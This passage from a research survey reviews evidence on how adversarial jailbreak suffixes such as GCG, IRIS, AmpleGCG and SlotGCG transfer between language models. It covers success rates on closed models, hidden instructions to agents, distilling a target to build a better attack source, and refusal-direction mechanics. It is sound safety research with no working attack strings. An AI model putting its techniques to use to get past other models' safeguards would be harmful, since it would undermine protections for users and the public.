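Three studies from 2026 tested ordinary GCG on newer models. Luo and Han used 100 requests from JailbreakBench and allowed 15 attempts at each, at temperature 1 so that replies varied. They counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded. They also allowed 15 attempts at each plain request, a fairer baseline than a single try.

| At least one success in 15 attempts (%) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
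|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 56 | 7 | 5 |
| With GCG | 99 | 15 | 2 |

GCG suffixes still raised the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 by 43 percentage points. On GPT-4o, they added only eight successes out of 100 requests, and much of that difference could be due to chance. On Claude Sonnet 4, requests with the suffixes succeeded slightly less often than requests without them.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 seem to have become resistant to GCG suffixes, or to strange text of that kind, but they were still vulnerable to other jailbreaks. A method that disguises the request inside a template succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of those to Claude Sonnet 4, with 36 attempts each.

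The 99% rate on GPT-3.5 is largely due to the repeated attempts. Du and colleagues also used the 100 JailbreakBench requests, and the Transfer attack's suffixes succeeded on GPT-3.5 Turbo at rates of 5%, 14% and 2%, depending on the source model. The attack, the judge and possibly the model snapshot also differed, so the whole gap can't be attributed to how successes were counted. A timeline could make GPT-3.5 look either highly vulnerable or nearly secure, depending on which of these numbers it used.

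The drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 looks clearer. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* reports that transferred GCG suffixes succeeded on 31.3% of requests to GPT-4.1, compared with 16.3% for the same requests without a suffix. On GPT-5, both rates were 0%. Established methods that rewrite the prompt succeeded on more than 40% of requests to GPT-4.1 but also fell to 0% on GPT-5. Only the paper's own method succeeded on GPT-5, at a rate of up to 18.7%.

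These figures reflect both the model and the content filter in Microsoft's Azure service, which handled the requests. The paper reports that the filter stopped many replies, often after GPT-5 had begun to write a harmful answer. But the error message it reproduces attributes the block to a prompt that triggered the content policy, which would also fit a filter that reads the input. If the message doesn't show whether the filter blocked the prompt or the reply, users can't tell how much of the zero result is due to GPT-5 itself.

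### Hidden instructions to agents

Hofer and colleagues tested even newer models, but they used instructions hidden in an AI agent's data rather than harmful requests. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about whether a suffix can overcome a model's training to refuse.

Their strings from Qwen3-4B, which kept success rates of roughly 22% to 36% on larger Qwen3 models, did much worse on closed models.

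| Closed target | Strings for one task | Strings shared across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Below 2% | Below 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |

These low rates are stronger evidence of weak transfer because every string had worked on Qwen3-4B. The test was also large enough to detect frequent transfer, with 20 task pairs, up to four strings per pair and six trials per string.

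The test was too small to support strong conclusions from the 7.7% success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One task pair that always succeeded would add 5 percentage points, so two vulnerable pairs could produce the whole figure. Gemini may also have obeyed some of the hidden instructions without any optimised text, as Qwen3-4B did in some settings. Hofer and colleagues suggest that Gemini may share more weaknesses with Qwen than the other closed models do. That is possible, but supporting it would require knowing how often Gemini obeys the instructions alone.

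When hidden instructions failed on GPT-5, it was often because the model asked the user for more details before acting, even when the hidden text told it not to, rather than because it refused. This stops an attack that depends on the agent acting alone, although the model may not have recognised it as an attack. Hofer and colleagues still succeeded against GPT-5 in about 5% of trials with the rewriting method TAP, and the best version worked at least once on 30% of the task pairs.

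All the GCG strings came from one small model. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that optimising them on several models together, as Zou and colleagues did in 2023, might have raised the rates on closed models. None of the studies discussed here reports that experiment for agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the newest closed model in these tests of ordinary GCG, and GPT-5 is the newest tested with harmful requests. Luo and Han also tested GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only to check their defences, and they did not select GCG for that stage. Many papers on new suffix methods use older targets. *TAO-Attack* (2026) tried suffixes from Vicuna-7B on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. Its improved method reached a success rate of 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but had low rates on the other three, and ordinary GCG did worse on all of them.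 *SlotGCG* (2026) applied the 388 test requests from 2023 to models as recent as Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SALSA* (2026), which appeared in November, still used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o as its closed targets.

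## Later methods that report higher transfer

Several later papers attribute poor transfer to GCG rather than to the models. They argue that GCG optimizes the wrong objective, puts its tokens in a poor position and often keeps the wrong suffix. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) proposes a gradient-free search that can combine source models with different tokenizers. If these papers are right, a better search should produce strings that work on targets where GCG's strings failed.

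### A less demanding objective

In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that GCG transferred poorly even to models much weaker than the source. They optimised strings on Llama-3-8B with a lightly adapted GCG and tested them on HarmBench's 200 standard requests, with its classifier as the judge. Vicuna-7B complied 17.8% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues had recorded 21.5% for the same model, requests and classifier without a suffix, so the strings probably added nothing.

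Yang and colleagues attribute poor transfer to needless constraints in the objective. GCG optimizes for one exact opening to the response, although a model that is about to comply may use other words or formatting. Their version includes a plain-English instruction for how to begin the response, and its loss covers only the first tokens of the opening.

| ASR (%), strings from Llama-3-8B | GCG | Revised objective |
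|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (source) | 31.5 | 85.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.8 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.5 | 87.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8 | 72.2 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 24.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.2 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3 | 10.7 |

Each figure is the average of three runs, with one string per run, so the results don't come from selecting the most successful string. Across the seven targets, the mean rose from 18.4% to 50.3%. The revised strings averaged 77% on the four weaker targets but 15% on Llama 2, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemma. With Llama 2 as the source, the mean rose by a similar amount and the same kinds of target remained resistant.

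Most of the gain came from the plain-English instruction. Adding it without relaxing the loss raised the mean to 44.8%, while relaxing the loss without the instruction lowered it to 14.1%. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the models complied with the instruction alone, so its effect without the optimised text may account for part of the improvement on models such as Vicuna. It probably explains little of the improvement on GPT-3.5, since a similar instruction raised compliance only from 1.8% to 5.7% in the 2023 tests. The optimised text is also a prefix, placed before the request.

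The GPT-4 Turbo result is less impressive when compared with HarmBench, which tested the same snapshot on the same requests. There, the model complied with 7.0% of requests without a suffix and 21.0% with ordinary GCG suffixes optimised jointly on four models. The revised objective reached 13.5% and 16.7%, using one source model at a time. Using more source models seems to have helped at least as much as removing the constraints.

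### Picking the best of fifty suffixes

In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary GCG suffixes vary widely in how many requests they work on. They generated 50 suffixes on each of five open models, each suffix from a single request, and tried every suffix on all 50 requests. In one pool of suffixes that they tried on Llama 2, the average suffix worked on under 3% of requests and the best on 88%.

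For each target, they then compared the success rate from using each suffix only on its own request with the rate from using the best of the 50 suffixes on every request. With Llama-3-8B as the source, the first rate was between 8% and 44% on Vicuna and two versions of Mistral, and the second was between 26% and 94%. On GPT-3.5, the best suffix from each source worked on 50% to 92% of requests.

This is a serious objection to small transfer tests. Huang and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of suffixes have this general effect, so Meade and colleagues, who tested three suffixes per source model, could easily have missed them. But picking the best suffix barely helped against the most resistant targets. No suffix from another model worked on more than 4% of requests to Llama 2 or Llama 3, and the best rates were 6% on GPT-4o and 2% on GPT-4. This much larger search therefore supports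 the zero success rates that Meade and colleagues reported for Llama 2.

Choosing the best suffix and reporting its score on the same requests also overstates its success rate. The best GCG suffix from Llama-3-8B scored 50% on GPT-3.5 on the requests used to choose it, but 20% on 50 new requests. The size of this effect varies. In another check, a suffix from Llama 2 lost at most 8 percentage points on any open model when researchers tested it on new requests.

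### IRIS

Huang and colleagues' own method, IRIS, adds a term to the search objective that penalises the model's internal activity associated with refusing. It works with GCG or with AutoDAN, which produces readable prompts starting from a handwritten jailbreak. They optimised each string on a single request, using only Llama-3-8B, and tested the best of 50 strings on 50 new AdvBench requests.

| ASR of one string (%) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
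|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GCG with IRIS | 86 | 30 | 22 | 22 |
| AutoDAN | 72 | 14 | 60 | 56 |
| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90 | 52 | 86 | 76 |

The paper's headline rates all come from the AutoDAN version, including 76% on GPT-4o. On reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, it scored 54% on o1-mini, 48% on o1-preview, 66% on o3-mini and 90% on deepseek-reasoner. These are the highest single-string rates on such models in this literature, but the strings are readable text developed from a human-written starting point. For the nonsense suffixes of 2023, the relevant result is the rise from 2% to 22% on GPT-4o.

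Huang and colleagues give two different accounts of how they chose the best string. In one section, they choose the string that succeeds most often on a particular target, which would mean first sending that target 2,500 trial prompts. In another, the attacker queries the target only once per test request, which suggests that they ranked the strings on Llama-3-8B. The second procedure would be a stricter test of transfer.

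The new objective improved ordinary strings as well as the best one. When each AutoDAN string was tested only on the request it was made for, 2% worked on GPT-4o without IRIS and 54% worked with it.

The paper's success rate for o1-mini depends on how success is counted. An appendix lists the outcomes of 2,500 attempts, which is consistent with testing 50 strings on 50 requests. An input filter stopped 1,023 attempts, the model refused 939, and 538 succeeded. The average string therefore worked on 22% of requests, the best string worked on 54%, and at least one of the 50 strings worked on 88%.

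The judge was Llama Guard 2, which the researchers found more likely to miss successes than to report false ones. The choice of requests mattered more than the judge. On HarmBench's 200 requests, which were not used in the search, the success rate on GPT-4o was 44% according to Llama Guard 2, instead of 76%, and 56% according to HarmBench's own classifier. These rates can't be explained by GPT-4o complying with plain requests, since it complied with only 7% of them when Luo and Han allowed it 15 attempts at each.

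IRIS also provides the best evidence that a failed GCG attack is little indication of a model's robustness. Circuit Breakers, a defence, retrains a model to disrupt its own internal states when it starts to produce harmful text. When GCG was run directly on a Llama-3-8B with this defence, it succeeded on 2.5% of HarmBench requests. A single IRIS string generated on the undefended Llama-3-8B succeeded on 25% when used against the defended model.

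Transfer to Llama 2 remained low. Huang and colleagues generated GCG-based IRIS strings on Llama-3-8B and tested each one on the request it was made for. The strings worked on 82% to 90% of requests to Vicuna and the two Mistral models, but on 8% of requests to Llama 2. Huang and colleagues did not test Claude or Gemini.

### Moving the tokens

*SlotGCG* spreads its tokens through the request, favouring positions that weigh heavily in the model's attention. GCG puts its tokens at the end of the request, but in a pilot experiment on Llama 2, with a short string and a brief search, that was not the best position for any of 50 requests.

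For the transfer test, the researchers optimised one sequence of tokens on Vicuna-7B and inserted it into the 388 requests from 2023, adjusting the positions to each request's length.

| ASR (%) | GCG | SlotGCG |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (source) | 70.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 3.6 |

The sequence did slightly worse than GCG's on its source model and far better on GPT-3.5, as expected if fixed positions encourage overfitting. But GCG's baseline of 3.1% on GPT-3.5 is strangely low. In 2023, the better of two Vicuna suffixes scored 34.3% on GPT-3.5 with the same 388 requests, although the judge was different and the GPT-3.5 snapshot may have been too. Each column describes one sequence from one search, so luck in the search could account for much of the difference.

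A keyword filter and GPT-4 judged these replies, and no human checked them. When people reviewed SlotGCG's results on open models, its success rate fell from 96% to 82% on Llama-2-7B and from 98% to 68% on Qwen2.5, so the 50.8% is probably too high. On the newer closed models, the most successful combination of SlotGCG with another GCG variant reached only 6.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tests did not include Claude.

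*TAO-Attack* also used a single string to reach its 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers optimised the string on 25 requests and tested it on the full collection, including those 25, so the rate reflects both transfer to a new model and success on requests already used in the optimisation.

### Hundreds of suffixes per request

To build AmpleGCG, Liao and Sun trained a language model on successful GCG suffixes so that it could write hundreds of new ones for any request within seconds. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (Kumar, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used far more training examples and chose them with a stricter filter. For the attacks on closed models, both papers took their training examples from the two Vicuna and two Guanaco models used in 2023.

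The table shows the share of 50 AdvBench requests for which at least one suffix worked. The figures for GPT-4o come from the second paper.

| Method | Suffixes per request | GPT-3.5 (0125) | GPT-4 (0613) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, lowest-loss suffix | 1 | 12% | 0% | – |
| GCG, suffixes saved during the search | 140 | 56% | 2% | – |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 92% | 6% | 16% |
| AmpleGCG | 400 | 98% | 12% | – |
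| AmpleGCG-Plus | 200 | 96% | 12% | 18% |

Adding an agreeable phrase to the end of each suffix raised AmpleGCG-Plus's success rate to 100% on GPT-3.5 and 22% on GPT-4, but made no difference on GPT-4o. Liao and Sun's best-known figure, 99% on GPT-3.5, also includes this phrase. That figure can't be exact, because a success rate over 50 requests must be a multiple of 2%.

Both teams judged these replies strictly. Liao and Sun added two judges to their usual pair and read the apparent successes themselves. Kumar and colleagues required HarmBench's classifier and GPT-4 to agree. They also show that the judge used to train AmpleGCG needed replacing, because it had labelled a string of repeated brackets as a harmful reply.

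The results are therefore credible, but they reveal little about how often any individual suffix works. AmpleGCG-Plus succeeded on 9 of 50 requests to GPT-4o, using 200 suffixes per request, or 10,000 prompts in total. If only one suffix worked for each of those nine requests, 0.09% of the prompts succeeded, and if all 200 did, 18% succeeded. Kumar and colleagues don't report the actual figure. The suffixes are also tailored to each request, so even a high rate would not be evidence that a single suffix works across different requests. All the closed models tested were from OpenAI.

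### What repeated attempts add

If every suffix has a 5% chance of making the model comply with a request and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 suffixes works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 200 suffixes, success is almost certain.

AmpleGCG-Plus came close to this case on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Of the 200 suffixes tried on each request, about ten worked on average, or 5%. If the attempts had been independent, all 200 would have failed for fewer than one request in 10,000, but they all failed for 5 of the 100 test requests. The gap is wider for IRIS on o1-mini. Its 50 strings had an average success rate of 22%, so if the attempts had been independent, all 50 would have failed for almost no requests, but they all failed for 12%.

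Requests differ in difficulty, and this is the main reason why the simple formula fails. Imagine suffixes that work half the time on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest. Their average success rate is 5%, as before, but 20 attempts break only about 10% of requests instead of 64%. In general, if *p* is the chance of success on a given request and varies from one request to another, the any-success rate after *K* attempts is

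1 − E[(1 − *p*)^*K*]

where E is the average over requests. This is never higher than the rate one gets by putting the average *p* into the formula for independent attempts.

Measurements of repeated attempts show the same slowing. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) fitted the rate of at least one success in *N* attempts (ASR) with the power law −log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*). Under this law, the rate approaches 100% much more slowly than under the formula for identical requests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes such curves to averaging over problems of unequal difficulty. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law, but its alternative also depends on how success rates vary across prompts.

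Similar suffixes also tend to fail together. The candidates at one step of GCG differ by a single token, and AmpleGCG's suffixes all come from one model trained on the results of related searches. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an extreme case in which all 100 attempts at each request used the same prompt at temperature 0, so the replies could differ only through small irregularities in how the hardware processed them. The paper recommends reporting how many distinct replies the attempts produced.

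An attack can have a low success rate per attempt and still have a high any-success rate, the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both rates for an automated attack on a new model. In several areas, including cyberattacks and influence operations, single attempts rarely succeeded, but in most scenarios a persistent search could still find one that worked.

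### One string or a large pool

| Method | Strings behind each reported success rate | Judge | Closed families not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised objective (Yang and colleagues) | One, averaged over three runs | HarmBench classifier | Claude, Gemini |
| IRIS | One, the best of 50 | Llama Guard 2; HarmBench classifier on HarmBench | Claude, Gemini |
| SlotGCG | One | Keyword filter and GPT-4 | Claude |
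| AmpleGCG | Any of 200 or 400 | Four automatic judges and a manual check | Claude, Gemini |
| AmpleGCG-Plus | Any of 200 | HarmBench classifier and GPT-4 | Claude, Gemini |

The first three methods are evidence that one string can transfer. IRIS has the strongest results. Its best string worked on most requests to several closed models, but that string was readable text. Yang and colleagues' strings transferred reliably to weaker models without any selection, and SlotGCG's single sequence transferred well only to GPT-3.5. AmpleGCG and AmpleGCG-Plus show that a large pool contains a working suffix for nearly every request to GPT-3.5, but for fewer than a quarter of requests to GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

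The original search method accounts for much of the low transfer to Vicuna, Mistral, Qwen2 and GPT-3.5, where better strings raised success from modest rates to 70% or more. It doesn't explain the low transfer to Llama 2 and Gemma, where most strings from other models failed however researchers produced or selected them. GPT-4o falls in between, with 22% success for the best nonsense suffix and 76% for the best readable string. Researchers didn't test whether strings from these methods transfer to GPT-5, on which ordinary GCG suffixes had no success.

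## Why a suffix carries over to some models and not others

Better search methods greatly raised transfer to GPT-3.5 and Vicuna but raised it much less for Llama 2, so part of the difference must come from the models themselves. Researchers have proposed explanations based on two models' shared training history, on how similarly they represent text, and on what a suffix does inside a model as the model processes a request.

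### Shared ancestry

Zou and colleagues suggested that suffixes from Vicuna worked well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna is in some sense a distilled copy of it, meaning a model trained on its outputs. In research on images, attacks often transfer much better between distilled models than between independent ones. They therefore warned that the lower success rates on GPT-4 and Claude 2 might be misleading, since those models could be more robust or just less closely related to Vicuna. They wrote that an "ultimate test" would be to make similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and see whether success on the originals improved.

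One study optimised suffixes on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs and found that these suffixes transferred better than those from its other source models. If they transferred better because the source models were trained on Claude's outputs, the gain should be largest on Claude. But the study reported only an average over several black-box targets, which doesn't show whether it was.

| Invented success rates (%) | On GPT-3.5 | On Claude | Average |
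|---|---|---|---|
| Source trained on ChatGPT outputs | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| Source trained on Claude outputs | 60 | 20 | 40 |

The source trained on Claude's outputs has the higher average and does better on Claude, but it does better on GPT-3.5 by the same amount. It is just a better source. Let *T*(*A*, *B*) be the success rate on model *B* of suffixes from a student of model *A*. The effect of ancestry is then

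[*T*(*A*, *A*) − *T*(*B*, *A*)] − [*T*(*A*, *B*) − *T*(*B*, *B*)]

This is positive when each student does relatively better against its own teacher. In the example it is (50 − 60) − (10 − 20), which is zero.

A controlled test would start both students from the same base model and train them on responses to the same prompts, so that only the teacher differed. It would need many suffixes per student because separate searches give such different results. A third student trained on human-written responses would show how much any fine-tuning helps.

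Without that test, the evidence suggests that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations was not essential to the attack on GPT-3.5, though it may have helped. The better of the two Vicuna suffixes in 2023 worked about equally often on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In Wang and colleagues' tests, suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is not known to have been trained on ChatGPT conversations, also often worked on GPT-3.5.

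### Distilling a model to attack it

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran a more direct experiment in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They distilled Llama-3.1-8B into Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B into Llama-3.2-3B, and Gemma-2-27B into Qwen2.5-14B. Each student learned to imitate its teacher's responses to 52,000 harmless instructions, and the researchers never sent a teacher a harmful request. To keep each student from forgetting how to refuse, they mixed in 5,120 refusals it had written before training.

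They then took the jailbreaks that worked well on each student and tested them on its teacher. Transfer improved in all three pairs, both for a fixed collection of jailbreaks, most of them readable or encoded prompts, and for new GCG suffixes optimised on the students.

This is good evidence that an attacker can improve a source model by training it on harmless outputs from the target. It is weaker evidence about ancestry, because Angell and colleagues compared each student with the same model before training, not with a student of another model. Training on any good set of responses might have made the student a better source. The comparison also includes only jailbreaks above a chosen strength on the student. If training made a student harder to jailbreak, only the strongest prompts would pass that threshold, and those might work better on any target.

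Angell and colleagues attribute the improvement to similar internal representations. To measure similarity, they fed 10,000 harmless prompts to two models and recorded, for each prompt, which 100 others each model represented most similarly. If *G* and *G*′ are the two resulting sets of neighbour pairs, the similarity is

|*G* ∩ *G*′| / |*G* ∪ *G*′|

A score of 1 means the models agree on every neighbour. Distillation raised the score from 0.28 to 0.42 for the Gemma and Qwen pair, and by between 0.10 and 0.12 for the other pairs. Most of the increase came early in training. Transfer changed somewhat differently over training, which the researchers attributed to measuring similarity at only one layer.

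They also compared 20 open models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families without distilling them. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Strength was also a good predictor for some dissimilar pairs, but it was a poor predictor for none of the very similar ones.

That score is the probability that a jailbreak that worked on the target had been stronger on the source than one that failed, not the transfer rate. If 10 of 10,000 jailbreaks worked on a target, and those were the 10 strongest on the source, the score would be perfect but the transfer rate would be 0.1%. So similarity could help an attacker choose which prompt to try without making success likely.

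### The refusal direction

Other researchers have looked for the specific part of a model's internal state that a suffix must change. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation, which can be treated as a point in space. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the reply. They defined the refusal direction as the difference between two averages:

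*v* = (mean activation for harmful prompts) − (mean activation for harmless prompts)

Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that subtracting this direction from a model's activations makes the model refuse less, and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. The direction therefore has a causal effect on refusal.

Let *a* be the activation for a request alone and *a*′ the activation for the same request with a suffix. Ball and colleagues measured how far the request alone points towards refusal, *a* · *v*, which they call refusal connectivity. The suffix push is the amount by which the suffix reduces this:

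push = *a* · *v* − *a*′ · *v*

A suffix can also move the activation sideways. The component of *a* that lies along *v* is

proj(*a*) = (*a* · *v* / ‖*v*‖²) *v*

and the orthogonal shift is the distance moved once those components have been removed:

shift = ‖(*a*′ − proj(*a*′)) − (*a* − proj(*a*))‖

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but suppose they had only two, and averaged (5, 2) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones. Then *v* is (4, 0), and only the first coordinate matters for refusal.

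| | Activation | Push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | (6, 3) | – | – |
| With suffix A | (2, 3) | 24 − 8 = 16 | 0 |
| With suffix B | (5, 7) | 24 − 20 = 4 | 4 |

Suffix A brings the request's activation close to those of harmless prompts along the refusal direction. Suffix B moves the activation slightly further in total, but mostly sideways. If refusal depends only on the position along the refusal direction, A is much more likely to work.

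Another model has its own activations and refusal direction, so suffix A might have a push of only 2 there. A suffix transfers only if its push inside the target model is large enough, and an attacker can't measure that push on a closed model.

### What predicted success in 40,000 suffixes

Ball and colleagues used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each of four open models: Qwen2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B. They tried each model's 10,000 suffixes on the 99 requests each suffix had not been optimised for, which produced 990,000 results per model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model served as the judge, and its labels matched a human's on 98.65% of 2,000 replies.

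These results are far from independent, because each request appears in 9,900 of them and each suffix in 99. Ball and colleagues therefore used mixed-effects logistic regressions, which give each request and each suffix its own baseline chance of success. The table shows how much the log-odds of success changed when a feature rose by one standard deviation, with all three features in the regression. The last column covers suffixes made on Llama 3.2 and tried on Qwen.

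| Change in log-odds | Qwen2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) | −1.26 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

On Qwen, a coefficient of 3.05 means that increasing a suffix's push by one standard deviation multiplies its odds of working by about 21. If nothing else changed, that increase would raise a 1% chance of working on a request to about 18%. On Llama 3.2, it would raise a 1% chance to a little under 3%.

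The orthogonal shift matters less, and its effect changes sign between models. When Ball and colleagues tested it alone, a larger shift was associated with more success on all four models. The effect on Llama 2 was large, but it became slightly negative once the regression included the push, probably because suffixes with a large orthogonal shift also tend to have a large push.

Vicuna answers some harmful requests even without a suffix, and the regressions covered all 100 requests. Its coefficient for refusal connectivity, −4.85, may therefore partly reflect which requests Vicuna refuses without a suffix, rather than how well suffixes transfer.

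Ball and colleagues also found that a suffix transfers better to requests that resemble the one it was made for. But similarity accounted for at most 5% of the variation in success, while the statistical model with the three geometric features accounted for 19% to 69%. Repetition in the test set therefore does not fully explain why a suffix works on many requests. This result and the first four columns of the table concern cross-prompt universality.

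### Transfer in one direction

There is much less evidence on cross-model transfer. Ball and colleagues ran this test on one pair of models, with 9,900 results in each direction. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. When suffixes were transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the three features had much the same effects as they did within Qwen. In the other direction, so few suffixes worked that the regression found no significant effects.

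They describe this as better transfer from a more aligned model to a less aligned one. Searching on a resistant model might produce stronger suffixes, as Wang and colleagues suggested. But Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to break with its own suffixes, and Llama 3.2 was the hardest. That difference could explain the whole asymmetry even if the suffixes were equally strong.

Similarity between two models can't alone explain why suffixes transfer better in one direction than the other. Angell and colleagues' measure of similarity is the same whichever model comes first, so an explanation must also include something that differs between the models, such as how hard it is to make each one comply.

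### From correlation to intervention

The regressions show that suffixes with a large push tend to work, but not that increasing the push would make a suffix work better. Ball and colleagues measured activations at the last position before the reply, when the start of the reply is almost determined. A large push could partly be a sign that the suffix has already worked through some other mechanism.

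They ran two interventions to test this. First, they had Vicuna reword each request ten times and compared each rewording's alignment with the refusal direction to its success rate. Suffixes worked less often on rewordings that pointed more towards refusal, but the correlation was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Alignment therefore accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success rate between rewordings, and rewording a request also changes things other than alignment.

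In the second, more informative intervention, the researchers added a term to GCG's loss that rewarded either a larger push or a larger orthogonal shift, then ran the search on Llama 3.2 with 20 requests. The best of six settings for the push raised the success rate from 1.38% to 2.14%, and the best setting for the shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65%. The strongest settings reduced the success rate below its starting level, perhaps because the extra term outweighed the original objective.

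The push result is based on 40,000 trials per setting and is probably real, although choosing the best of six exaggerates it somewhat. The shift result is based on 53 successes compared with 29, from only 100 suffixes per setting. Both counts also include trials of each suffix on its own request, so some of the gain may come from better attacks on that request rather than better transfer.

Neither intervention tested transfer between models. Huang and colleagues' results with IRIS come closer, because its gains on GPT-4o suggest that suppressing refusal inside a source model can help a suffix work on a different and much larger one. Ball and colleagues measured what happens inside the target model, but only for four open models with at most 13 billion parameters. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether IRIS strings have a large push inside GPT-4o.

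### Attacks on text and attacks on representations

Some attacks bypass text and change a model's internal representations directly. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that these attacks should not transfer unless the models' representations line up, whereas attacks on the input can transfer. They wanted to explain why text suffixes sometimes transferred between language models when optimised images had failed to transfer between vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text.

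Their mathematical argument uses two networks that always give the same output but represent the input differently. The first turns an input *x* into a representation *φ*(*x*) and computes *w* · *φ*(*x*), where *w* is a list of weights. The second uses the representation *Q*⁻¹*φ*(*x*) and the weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel out:

(*Q*ᵀ*w*) · (*Q*⁻¹*φ*(*x*)) = *w* · *φ*(*x*)

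Any change to *x* therefore affects both networks equally. But if an attacker adds the same vector *δ* to both networks' representations, the first output changes by *w* · *δ* and the second by *w* · *Qδ*. When *Q* is a random rotation, the second change is as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one. The best possible attack on the first network has an average effect on the second that is about √(2/(π*H*)) as large, where *H* is the number of dimensions, or 1.2% as large when *H* is 4,096.

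The proof shows why an attack on representations can fail to transfer even between networks that behave identically. It doesn't explain when text suffixes transfer, because it assumes identical behaviour, which guarantees that they do. If Vicuna and Llama 2 computed the same function, for example, every suffix that broke one would also break the other.

The experiments support the claim about representations. Gupta and colleagues attacked language models with soft prompts, sequences of freely adjustable vectors that replace ordinary tokens in the model's input. Soft prompts that worked on one model almost never worked on an independently developed one. They did transfer among a small Llama 3 model and 12 checkpoints from fine-tuning it on three datasets. The average cosine similarity between activations was above 0.9 for any two of these 13 related models and below 0.05 for independently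 developed models.

Gupta and colleagues also optimised text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and tested them, without any image, on 14 others. The same text suffix could work on every request to one model and on none to another. Transfer seemed stronger when the source and target used the same underlying language model, while the component that processes images made little difference.

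### Suffixes and images on LLaVA

A year earlier, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) had directly compared text and image jailbreaks in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*. They attacked Chameleon-7B, a Meta model that converts both text and images into tokens. They optimised GCG suffixes and images on 1, 10 or 20 requests, then tested them on three models with 80 new requests. The images in the table were optimised on 10 requests by two different methods.

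| ASR (%) | Chameleon-7B (source) | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Suffix from 1 request | 17.5 | 2.5 | 21.3 |
| Suffix from 10 requests | 50.0 | 6.3 | 41.3 |
| Suffix from 20 requests | 46.3 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Image, one-hot method | 53.8 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Image, embedding method | 72.5 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

On LLaVA, a vision-language model built on Llama 3, the best suffix raised the success rate by 32.5 percentage points. The images raised it by only 1.2 points, which is one request out of 80, although they had done at least as well as the suffixes on the source model.

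The 32.5-point gain comes from the best of three suffixes. The suffix from 20 requests worked almost as well on the source model but did slightly worse on LLaVA than no attack. The average gain across the three suffixes is about 15 points, which is still far more than for the images.

Chameleon's conversion of images into tokens blocks gradients, so Rando and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation while searching for jailbreak images. When they restored the normal conversion in a related test, the success rate of images made with the embedding method fell from 70% to zero, even on Chameleon-7B, so it is unsurprising that these images failed on other models. Images made with the one-hot method still worked on 47.5% of requests in that test, which makes them a fairer comparison, but they failed on the other models too.

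### Attention and perceived intent

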